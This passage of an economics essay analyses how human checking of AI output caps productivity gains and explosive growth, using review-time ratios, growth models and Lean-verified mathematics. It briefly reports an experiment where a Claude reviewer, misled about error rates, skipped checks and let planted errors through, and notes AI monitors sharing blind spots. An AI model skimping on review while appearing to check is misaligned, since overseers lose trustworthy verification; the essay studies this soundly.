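Automatic tests can cut checking time without letting more errors through. In one of Liang's examples, where 30% of decisions are novel, human effort per decision falls from 0.37 to 0.08 when software can check all the output. Most of the remaining effort goes into telling the AI what to do, since a test can reject a wrong answer without revealing the right one.

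Another AI can also do the checking, but it can check too little if it is told the drafts are more reliable than they are. Lijo had a Claude model review short financial briefs that sometimes contained a planted error. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. But when Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, and the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and an error remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it caught every error.

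One person can also oversee several AIs at once. GPT-5.6 has a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. An analyst who reads one draft while the AIs prepare others no longer loses time waiting, but she still has to read each draft. If a draft takes 40 minutes to produce and 30 minutes to check, two agents already produce drafts faster than she can check them, and adding more agents would only lengthen her queue.

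### How many workers' output can one person check?

Sampling and automatic tests both reduce the average checking time, v. A simple way to compare them is to divide H by v. In the time a person would need to do one job, a checker can pass H/v jobs, so H/v is the number of workers' output that one checker can handle. In GDPval it is 3.7. For the five-hour brief, it depends on how the firm checks:

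| How the firm checks | Average checking time per brief | H/v |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst traces every figure | 60 minutes | 5 |
| An analyst reads each brief | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Software checks the figures and an analyst skims the rest | 10 minutes | 30 |
| An analyst reads one brief in ten | 3 minutes | 100 |
| An analyst reads one brief in fifty | 36 seconds | 500 |
| Nobody checks | None | No limit |

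In the first three rows, the AI is a checked assistant. An AI whose employer audits one brief in fifty counts as an autonomous worker. The two milestones therefore lie on one scale, and a firm can move along it in small steps as it learns how much it can trust the AI.

Lijo's example suggests that a firm that checks every draft would also speed up smoothly as errors become rarer. By its formula for the best checking time, a reviewer of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand should spend 16 minutes if 20% of drafts contain an error, which makes H/v about 6. At 2%, the reviewer should spend 4 minutes, and H/v is 21. At 1%, the time falls below a minute and H/v passes 100. Below 0.85%, the reviewer should not check at all. Real reviewers may cut their checking less gradually. When Lijo told the Claude reviewer the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases.

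A firm can raise H/v immediately by telling reviewers to read less, so the ratio is meaningful only if the checking works. Lijo describes an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who also got some guidance on using it finished in 26 minutes instead of 38, but were right only 60% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those working without AI.

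Instruction time matters more as checking time shrinks. Suppose the analyst still spends ten minutes explaining each brief. If the firm audits one brief in fifty, H/v is 500, but the firm gets only 28 times as many briefs from each hour of her time. With no checking at all, the limit would be 30 times. For output to stop depending on human time, the firm would need an AI that can also decide which briefs to write, or produce hundreds of them from a single request.

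## Could checked AI transform an economy without working alone?

An analyst who uses AI to finish her briefs three times as fast can spend the hours she saves on more briefs or on other work. That alone wouldn't transform an economy, because most people don't write briefs. But if AI saved enough hours for enough people in other jobs too, total output could rise sharply even with a person approving every piece of AI work.

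Eric Drexler made a similar argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task, including some that help develop new services. People could combine them to do almost anything without building a general agent that pursues its own goals. But some of these services would presumably run without anyone checking each result, so the argument doesn't establish how much of the benefit would remain if people checked them all.

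### From a speedup to total output

Suppose AI makes some tasks k times as fast, and therefore k times as cheap, and these tasks account for a share s of all costs. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. If σ is one, people buy so much more of a cheaper task that its share of spending stays the same. The cost of producing one unit of output falls from 1 to

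P = [(1 − s) + s·k^−(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

and the same resources then produce 1/P times as much as before.

For example, let s be 0.34 and k be 3.7. The value of s comes from Matthew Barnett's 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, which found that people could do about 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely. The value of k is the highest speedup that the review times in GDPval allow.

Out of every hundred workers, 34 do computer work and 66 do everything else. After the speedup, about 9 people can do the work of those 34. When σ is near zero, 75 people can therefore produce what used to take a hundred, so a hundred people produce 33% more, which is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 43%, because firms and customers switch partly to the work that has become cheaper, and as σ approaches one the gain reaches 56%.

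| Speedup of computer tasks | Gain in output, σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (GPT-5.5's GDPval score, one try) | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| 3.7 (flawless drafts, full review) | 33% | 43% | 56% |
| 10 (the investment firm's ceiling) | 44% | 70% | 119% |
| 100 | 51% | 108% | 379% |
| Unlimited | 52% | 130% | No limit |

If the gains from a 3.7-fold speedup arrived over ten years, on top of the usual 2% growth, the economy would grow 5.0% to 6.6% a year. Output would rise sharply, but growth would be far from explosive. Even an unlimited speedup would give growth of only about 11% a year at σ = 0.5.

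The table also suggests that people disagree about how much checking matters because they assume different values of σ. When σ is near zero, a 3.7-fold speedup achieves almost two-thirds of what an unlimited one would, because the work AI can't do still holds back the economy. At σ = 0.5, it achieves a third. As σ approaches one, the gain from removing human review grows without limit. So someone who thinks tasks are hard to substitute for one another has less reason to wait for AI that works alone.

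These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on some generous assumptions. One is that every firm uses AI for all of its computer work within ten years. If firms used it for only half of that work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 19% and growth would be about 3.8% a year, just short of a sharp rise. The speedup of 3.7 is also a ceiling for well-specified tasks with flawless drafts, and AI may hardly shorten other computer work, such as negotiations and meetings. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the AI and treats the time people save as equally productive.

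The cost share is also uncertain, because 34% is a share of tasks, and some tasks cost more than others. Barnett cites an earlier study in which jobs that people could do entirely from home made up 37% of US jobs but 46% of wages, which suggests that computer work is relatively expensive. But firms also pay for buildings and equipment. If wages are 64% of costs, the figure Anthropic uses, s falls to about 0.22. The gain at σ = 0.5 would then be 25%, enough for growth of about 4.3% a year. Firms might also invest more as their workers became more productive, which would add to the gain.

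### Why published estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is much smaller. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, and got a gain in total factor productivity of at most 0.66% over the decade. Anthropic used the same basic method and got 1.1 percentage points a year, around 17 times as much.

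Their inputs explain the difference. Acemoglu counted only tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years, and based the savings on early experiments with people using AI assistants. Anthropic assumed universal adoption for the tasks people already bring to Claude, and relied on Claude's estimates of the savings. Claude estimated that the median conversation saved 84% of the time, while the controlled trials Anthropic lists found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss.

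In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used Acemoglu's framework but read the evidence more optimistically. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 (roughly Acemoglu's figure) and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. They also compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and got an estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

With σ at one, the formula gives Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points for labor productivity if AI makes about 11% of all work five times as fast. The illustration above has a smaller speedup but applies it to three times as much work, so its gain is larger. The share of work that AI speeds up therefore matters at least as much as the speedup on each task, and that share is hard to measure. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated its calculation with a million conversations, counting only tasks that appeared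 at least 200 times. It chose this cutoff because the result matched the earlier 1.8 points. When it included tasks that appeared as few as 15 times, the estimate rose to about 5 points a year.

The same report responds to the criticism that workers have to check AI's output. Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, and the estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in its Claude app. For businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the estimate fell to 1.0.

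But this adjustment accounts for how often Claude fails without adding the time people spend checking its work. Suppose Claude cuts the five-hour brief to one hour and succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's method gives a speedup of 3.6. If the analyst also spends half an hour checking every brief and redoes one in five from scratch, the speedup is only 2. The adjustment is accurate if workers know in advance which parts of a job Claude can do and use it only for those, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

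Anthropic also considered what happens when the tasks within a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. With σ at 0.5 within each job and the adjustment for failures, AI would add only 0.6 to 0.8 points a year to labor productivity growth, bringing it to a little under 3%. At σ = 1.5, before any adjustment for failures, AI would add 2.2 to 2.6 points, because workers could concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most.

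### What full automation of remote work would add

Barnett asked what would happen if AI fully automated remote work, which corresponds to the autonomous worker. Barnett assumed that tens of billions of digital workers would increase remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people they displaced would move to other tasks. The US economy then doubles if σ is 0.5, and becomes more than ten times as large if σ is 10. If this growth took ten years, it would average more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second.

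Barnett thinks the larger figure is more likely, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, and output fell by 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Barnett infers that remote work can easily replace in-person work. Studies of how well skilled workers substitute for unskilled ones mostly put σ between 1 and 3, and Barnett thinks the true value may be closer to 4. The 0.5 comes from studies of food, which people can't easily replace with other goods.

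However, the pandemic is weak evidence for an elasticity as high as 10. The tasks that moved online were the ones people could most easily do from home, so we can infer little from their success about surgery or bricklaying. Government spending also supported the economy during those months.

A deeper problem with applying the result to a thousandfold increase in remote work is that the elasticity can be high at first and then fall. It can fall because even digital products need some physical work, such as building data centers or delivering goods. Suppose the most digital products still need one hour of physical work in every ten. If everyone switched to making them, free digital labor would make the economy at most ten times as large. If they need one hour in two, the limit is a doubling. An economy could therefore look very flexible during a pandemic and still run into a bottleneck long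 before it had a thousand times as much remote work.

Easy substitution would also increase the gains from checked AI. With σ at 10, a 3.7-fold speedup of computer tasks would make the economy 3.3 times as large. But checked AI can't multiply output by more than its speedup, even if everyone moves into the work it speeds up.

| Estimate | What AI does | Added growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
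| Acemoglu | Cuts costs by 14% on 4.6% of work | Under 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same framework, more favorable evidence | 0.68 points (0.07 to 1.24) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Speeds up tasks people already bring to Claude | 1.8 points |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Same, adjusted for failures | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Same, with σ at 0.5 within jobs | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| Illustration above, σ = 0.5 | Speeds up all computer tasks 3.7 times | 3.6 points |
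| Epoch AI, σ = 0.5 | Does all remote work alone | About 7 points |
| Epoch AI, σ = 10 | Does all remote work alone | More than 25 points |

Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, Anthropic's are for labor productivity, and those in the last three rows are for total output. Despite these differences, the published estimates for AI as an assistant all fall short of a sharp rise. The case for a sharp rise depends on AI spreading to much more work than people used it for in 2025, or on checking reducing the speedups by less than Anthropic's adjustments imply.

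### Co-workers and co-pilots

All these estimates largely take the organization of work as given. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) instead models how firms would reorganize around AI, and compares AI that can work alone with AI that can only advise people.

In their model, people differ in how much they know, and their work consists of solving problems of varying difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, but answering takes that person's time. Firms therefore give routine problems to people who know less and save their experts for the harder ones. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. An agent can be a co-worker, which takes on problems itself, or a co-pilot, which only helps when a person gets stuck.

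Output is higher when AI can be a co-worker, because co-pilots are useful only while there are people to advise. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so once everyone who wants advice has it, some computers stand idle and the price of computing power falls to zero. AI co-workers can use those idle computers. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can solve 42.5% of problems, and helping with a problem takes an expert half as long as attempting one. An expert can support about three and a half of these AI co-workers. Further AIs can work without support and still solve 42.5% of the problems they attempt.

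Co-pilots help the least knowledgeable people most, because they give cheap advice without competing for routine work. The most knowledgeable people do better with co-workers, which take over routine work and let each expert apply their knowledge to more problems. AI co-workers that know little can leave the least knowledgeable people worse off, partly because the best experts switch from helping people to helping AI. If the co-workers know enough, the least knowledgeable people also gain, because they can ask the AI for help. People who know exactly as much as an AI co-worker always lose.

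Even so, an economy may not have to wait for AI co-workers to see large gains. An AI that can do two jobs will naturally produce at least as much as the same AI restricted to one of them, and Ide and Talamàs don't estimate how large the difference is. They also compare the two arrangements at the same level of AI knowledge, but firms may have checked assistants years before they have AI that can work unchecked.

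The model also leaves out errors that look right, which are the reason checking is necessary. Its AI co-workers either solve a problem or fail visibly, so experts spend time only on the failures. If a fifth of the answers were wrong but looked right, experts would have to read the correct ones too, and could support fewer AIs. A checked assistant that writes first drafts is therefore somewhere between the paper's two types. It does routine work, as a co-worker does, but the amount it can do is limited by the time people have to review it.

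### Mathematics, where checking is nearly free

Mathematicians can check some AI work almost without reading it. They use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. At one line every ten seconds, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than twenty years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked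 the logic.

People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gives this step as a reason why human scrutiny remains necessary. But the statement is short, experts had already vetted it, and checking it would have taken no longer if the proof had been twice as long. Liang's argument that human effort grows with the size of a job assumes that people inspect a fixed share of the output, which they don't have to do here.

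Mathematics has changed very quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. The total combines both kinds of solution, so we can't tell from it whether AI had to work alone to solve the problems.

AI results in mathematics have needed varying amounts of human guidance. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to a Quanta article summarized by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The results in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, needed much less guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had made significant autonomous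 contributions to research mathematics by July.

So AI can already do some very difficult work alone, but people can't necessarily use that work without checking it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released 372 results, a success rate of roughly 9%. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and most of the others solved special cases. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

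When checking is cheap enough, an AI can fail most of the time and still be very productive. A 9% success rate would make an AI useless to the experts in GDPval, who save time only if more than 27% of its drafts are acceptable. In mathematics, the same rate yielded hundreds of results, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000 each. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result would cost only about $1,000 to $10,000.

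Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians had to read the others or trust them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Each statement may take little time to check, but there were well over a hundred of them.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, which takes much longer than certifying it. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres includes, expects that distilling its ideas will take years. A firm that needed only a correct answer could skip this step.

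An AI that finds proofs without help is still a checked assistant if people accept its proofs only after Lean has checked them. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that checked AI can transform a field when a test can replace most of the human review. Few jobs have such a test. For example, no software can prove that an investment brief's recommendation is sound. Mathematics is also a very small part of the economy. If it made up 0.1% of costs, an unlimited speedup would raise output by only 0.2% at σ = 0.5, not counting anything people later built with the new theorems.

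## Why do arguments for explosive growth need AI labor that grows with computing power?

Checked AI might double the growth rate for a decade, but the boost would end once every firm had adopted it. People who expect explosive growth of 30% a year instead expect each year's output to pay for the AI workers that raise the next year's output.

In arguments for explosive growth, firms spend part of what the economy produces on chips, data centers and electricity. The extra computing power runs more AI workers, who produce more output, which pays for more computing power. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a factory owner who earns more can buy more of them. **Accumulable labor** is labor that people can increase by investing in the same way.

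Human labor breaks the feedback loop because a country can't double its workforce just by doubling its output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more laptops. At first people get more done, but eventually everyone has a laptop and another one adds nothing. AI that could do the work of both the laptop and its user would remove this limit.

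Davidson argues that more output used to lead to more labor. In farming societies, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since then.

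The ancient figures are very uncertain, and most research on growth over such long periods attributes the acceleration to a single change around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson still thinks the loop played an important part. He puts the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if AI can do any job more cheaply than a person, and the overall chance by 2100 at more than 10%.

### Three arguments for 30% growth

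Erdil and Besiroglu make three separate arguments for explosive growth. The first is about what happens when people invest in everything at once. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Technology improves with research:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

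Here I is spending on research, λ measures how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of the US economy. At that value, doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25%. If AI can do all the work, β should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and all its workers would double output. λ/φ and β then add up to 1.32, and doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2.5, which is more than enough to double the inputs again.

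If people still do the work, K contains only machines. In their second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu give labor a weight of 0.7 in production, which leaves 0.3 for machines. With β at 0.3, the sum is 0.62. Doubling the machines and the research then raises output by 54%, which is too little to double them again, so the feedback loop dies out.

The second argument assumes no technological progress at all. Growth can still reach 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough:

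c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

where c is the cost of the hardware and electricity for an AI that does the work of one average person, and s is the saving rate, the share of output that the economy invests. If s is 20%, an AI worker can cost at most about $15,000. If s is 40%, the limit is about $40,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a cost of about $15,000 from 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. That cost is right at the limit for a saving rate of 20%. With a higher estimate for the brain, the cost is ten times as large and growth is only about 6%. The calculation also assumes that AI software is as efficient as a brain, and it leaves out the cost of robots. However, computing hardware keeps getting cheaper, which lowers the cost.

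The third argument is about a large one-time gain that arrives quickly. If AI can do all but a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost, output is multiplied by

f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. When people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 58% a year. Even over seventeen years it is a little more than 30%.

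This assumes a practically unlimited amount of AI work on the other nine-tenths of tasks, which is why it seems to allow explosive growth while people still do important work. If people had to check that work, and AI therefore made it only ten times as fast, the same model would give a gain of 6.8 times instead of a hundred. At a speedup of 3.7 times, the ceiling from OpenAI's GDPval timings, the gain would be 3.1 times. Spread over ten years, these gains mean growth of 21% and 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

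Erdil and Besiroglu also treat human supervision as a set of tasks that AI can't take over. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, output rises only about eightfold, which they accept could prevent explosive growth. But they consider both values pessimistic, and they put the chance that difficulties in controlling AI block explosive growth at 10% to 33%. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work.

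### An economy that doesn't need people

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work without human input or guidance. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and logistics as examples. He calls other work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, supplementary because growth can continue without more of it. In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

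Total output then depends on the sum of the economy's computing power and the computing power that would be needed to replace its workers. Adding computers raises output even if the number of people stays the same, so the economy grows as fast as its computing power. If AI also does the research, the economy grows faster than its computing power. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32, output would grow about 1.32 times as fast as computing power, so 23% more computing power each year would produce 30% growth.

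People still earn wages in this economy, but no more than it would cost to replace them with computers, and wages shrink toward zero as a share of total income. Restrepo remarks that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his AGI world "we would not be missed."

Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing, so his model contains only part of the loop, and growth becomes explosive only if computing power grows explosively. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this a serious gap. They point out that the performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

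If chips stopped getting cheaper, computing power could grow only as fast as spending on it. That wouldn't rule out explosive growth, since Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument assumes constant hardware prices. But growth would then depend entirely on how much output people reinvest and how much labor each dollar buys.

Thompson and colleagues also relax Restrepo's definition of AGI. They argue that AI only has to be able to do a set of tasks that is enough for output to grow without limit. An economy could therefore grow explosively even if people still did some jobs, such as professional sports, but not if people had to check each piece of work in that set.

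### What checking does to the loop

To see why, suppose each unit of AI work needs v hours of human checking, and people have T hours a year for it. If computing power can supply C units of AI work, then

usable AI labor = the smaller of C and T/v

For example, a million checkers who each work 2,000 hours a year work 2 billion hours in total. If each job takes half an hour to check, they can check 4 billion jobs a year. New data centers add to the economy's output until AI completes 4 billion jobs a year, after which nobody has time to check the extra work.

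Once checkers are the limit and their number is fixed, usable AI labor can grow only if T rises or v falls. For output to grow by 30% a year, T/v must also grow by 30% a year. If T stays constant, v must fall by about 23% a year (to 1/1.3 of its previous value). This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that there is no other technical progress, that buildings and machines grow along with AI labor, and that AI already does nearly all the work apart from checking.

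| Growth in output | Required fall in v per year | Checking time after ten years, starting from 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (sharp rise) | 3.8% | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 9.1% | 12 minutes |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 23.1% | 2 minutes |

Checking is much easier to reconcile with a sharp rise in output than with explosive growth. Reviewers who spent 20 minutes on a brief instead of 30 could still read it. After ten years of explosive growth, they would have about two minutes per brief, and after twenty years, less than ten seconds.

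People could also leave other jobs to become checkers. If the share of the workforce checking AI output rose from 10% to 100%, T would rise tenfold and then stop rising, because nobody would be left to recruit. That increase would let usable AI labor grow by 30% a year for almost nine years with no change in v, although total output would grow more slowly because the new checkers would give up their other work.

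Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It predicts that people will manage teams of AI agents and stay liable for what the agents do. In its growth model, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably toward the lower end. That would be fast by historical standards, but not explosive.

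The rule that usable AI labor is the smaller of two numbers may be too strict. Catalini and colleagues describe human verification as the cap on growth, but their equations set a looser limit. Only the share of AI labor that people can afford to verify counts as productive, but this labor and human oversight can partly substitute for each other. If oversight hours stay the same, doubling the verified AI labor still raises output, though by less than double. Checking then slows the loop without stopping it. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether computing power can replace some of the human checking.

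### Could checking time fall by 23% a year?

A second AI could shorten checking by reading every draft and passing only the doubtful ones to a person. If it passed on one in ten, v would fall by 90%, nearly nine years of the required decline. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. A checker that misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft saves time without making the draft safer to use.

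Tests are more dependable where they exist. A computer that checks a proof in Lean does most of the reviewer's work, so Catalini and colleagues count any check that a test can perform as ordinary machine work. But they note that some outcomes take a long time to become clear. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. Experienced people can judge such cases sooner, but they are scarce and expensive. If firms also train fewer juniors, T could shrink, and v would have to fall even faster.

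An AI's good track record can reduce checking time in large jumps. A firm that stops reading every brief and instead audits one in fifty cuts v by 98% at once, as much as fifteen years of decline at 23% a year. A steady decline is more likely across the whole economy than in any one job, because firms would come to trust AI with different kinds of work at different times.

But an AI whose employer spends 30 minutes auditing one brief in fifty, an average of 36 seconds per brief, is already an autonomous worker. If v starts at 30 minutes per brief and falls by 23% a year, it reaches that average after fifteen years. So where people check work by reading it, explosive growth with checked assistants would soon turn the assistants into autonomous workers. The two milestones differ mainly in timing, since growth could speed up years before anyone would say the AI works alone.

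An AI whose work must always pass a trusted test is a checked assistant, however little time people spend on it, but its labor can still grow with computing power because computers run the test. The loop needs the human time per unit of work to keep falling, and an AI that never has its work checked is only one way to achieve that. The time people spend on instructions must also fall, or it becomes the new limit.

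Research might restore the loop while people are still checking. If some output is spent on research into better checking, and that research lowers v, then output indirectly buys more usable labor. With the weights from Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments (0.32 for research, 0.3 for machines and 0.7 for labor), growth would accelerate if each doubling of research spending eventually cut checking time by more than about 31%. On the same figures, research in general cuts production costs by about 20% per doubling. Research on checking would therefore have to be considerably more productive than ordinary research, which is possible in a field this new but hard to count on.

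### Limits that remain when AI works alone

Even if people never had to check anything, growth could run into shortages of land or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the energy reaching Earth from the sun is about a thousand times what people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Without any gains in efficiency, output could grow about 67-fold before land ran short. At 30% a year that would take about sixteen years, so a land shortage might end explosive growth but not stop it from starting. Building fast enough is another problem. China's economy grew about 10% a year for decades while catching up with richer countries, and explosive growth would have to be three times as fast.

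Physical work could also remain expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this possibility to Restrepo's model and finds that people can then keep a share of total income even if computing power grows without limit. Research may also speed up less than the formulas imply. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell points out that any number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. The standard formula has no such limit. Trammell adds, however, that AI might coordinate large projects better than people do.

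Regulation could also slow growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back such a valuable technology for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but smugglers got both out and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at between 10% and 33%. One rule they mention would bar hospitals from using AI without adequate human supervision. If that meant a doctor had to review every diagnosis, the number of diagnoses would again depend on the number of doctors, even if the AI no longer needed their help.

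## How do growth and takeoff models count work that people still check?

Economists who model AI's effect on growth usually start from the share of tasks that AI has automated. Forecasters often turn that share into a milestone by choosing an **automation threshold**, such as 20% or 100% of tasks, and estimating when AI will reach it. Both groups have to decide how to count a task that AI does and a person then checks.

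Suppose a job takes a worker 100 minutes, 73 to do the work and 27 to check it. (The split borrows from GDPval, where reviewing a product took 27% as long as making one.) AI then takes over the doing, instantly and well enough that nothing needs redoing, but the worker still checks every result. A modeler could describe this job in three ways:

- It is fully automated, if a task counts once AI has cut the human time by at least half. Here the time has fallen from 100 minutes to 27.
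- It is 73% automated, if partly automated tasks count as fractions.
- It is not automated at all, if a task counts only when no person is involved.

The worker completes 3.7 times as many jobs whichever description the modeler picks, but the choice can move a milestone's date by years. In a hypothetical economy, every job splits like this one. Each year AI learns to do the work in another tenth of all jobs, and people stop checking that work five years after AI learns it.

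| What counts as automated | 20% automated | 50% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least halves the time | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| Fractions of a task | Year 2.7 | Year 6.4 | Year 15 |
| Only work with no person involved | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 15 |

In year five, a forecaster who counts only work with no person involved would still record no automation, even though the economy could already produce 57% more with the same hours of work, which is growth of about 9.5% a year. The halved-time rule overstates automation in year ten, when it counts all work as automated although people still check half of all jobs.

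### What counts as automated

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as "exposed" to AI if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. Checked work therefore qualifies if the checking is quick enough. A task that takes a person 100 minutes without AI counts in full if checking and repair take 49 minutes, but not at all if they take 51. Exposure is a reasonable guide to where checked assistants could help, but not to when people will stop being needed. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect starts from these ratings.

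Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being very useful to being able to do all mental work. It measures takeoff from when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that it would be "profitable for organisations" to adapt their software and workflows so that AI can do the task, and that they could finish "within 1 year if they made this one of their priorities". There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of every person who does the task.

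The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson acknowledges. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labor.

Neither condition mentions a reviewer. Adding a review step could be one of the workflow adjustments, and then AI that drafts documents for people to check would count toward the 20%. But Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's decision about which pipe to open first. Checking is a cognitive task under this definition, so AI must take over checking too before the total reaches 100%. On the most natural reading, our example job is 73% automated.

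So checked assistants can meet the first threshold in Davidson's model but not the second. The model's median estimate of the time between the two is about three years, and the middle 80% of outcomes runs from under one year to more than twelve. If firms find it hard to automate only part of a job, the gap shrinks, because AI good enough to be worth adopting might arrive only shortly before AI that can do everything. Checked assistants would then have little time to transform the economy before autonomous workers replaced them.

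These thresholds describe what AI could do if firms chose to use it. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, expects that if AI does what people want, its use will spread more slowly than its capabilities, taking about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. People would presumably keep checking AI's work on some of those tasks for years after it no longer needed checking. Davidson also expects AI to do especially well at tasks where verifying an answer is easier than producing one, partly because people can then trust the results. The first 20% may therefore consist largely of work that is quick to check.

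The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sets stricter milestones. In its December 2025 model, an automated coder is AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, and a later milestone requires AI to take over the research as well. An AI whose code programmers still had to approve would fall short of the first milestone, even if it let ten of them do the work of a hundred. In the model, AI can speed up research before that point, so checked AI can still bring the milestone closer.

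### What the equations do with a checker

A definition matters less if the equations behind it treat checking sensibly, but they often don't. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least

1 / (1 − x)

because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI workers are so plentiful that they do far more of the automated tasks than people used to, the multiple can rise to

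1 / (1 − x)^3

on Davidson's best guess about how well tasks substitute for one another. Automating half of all tasks would multiply output by two to eight.

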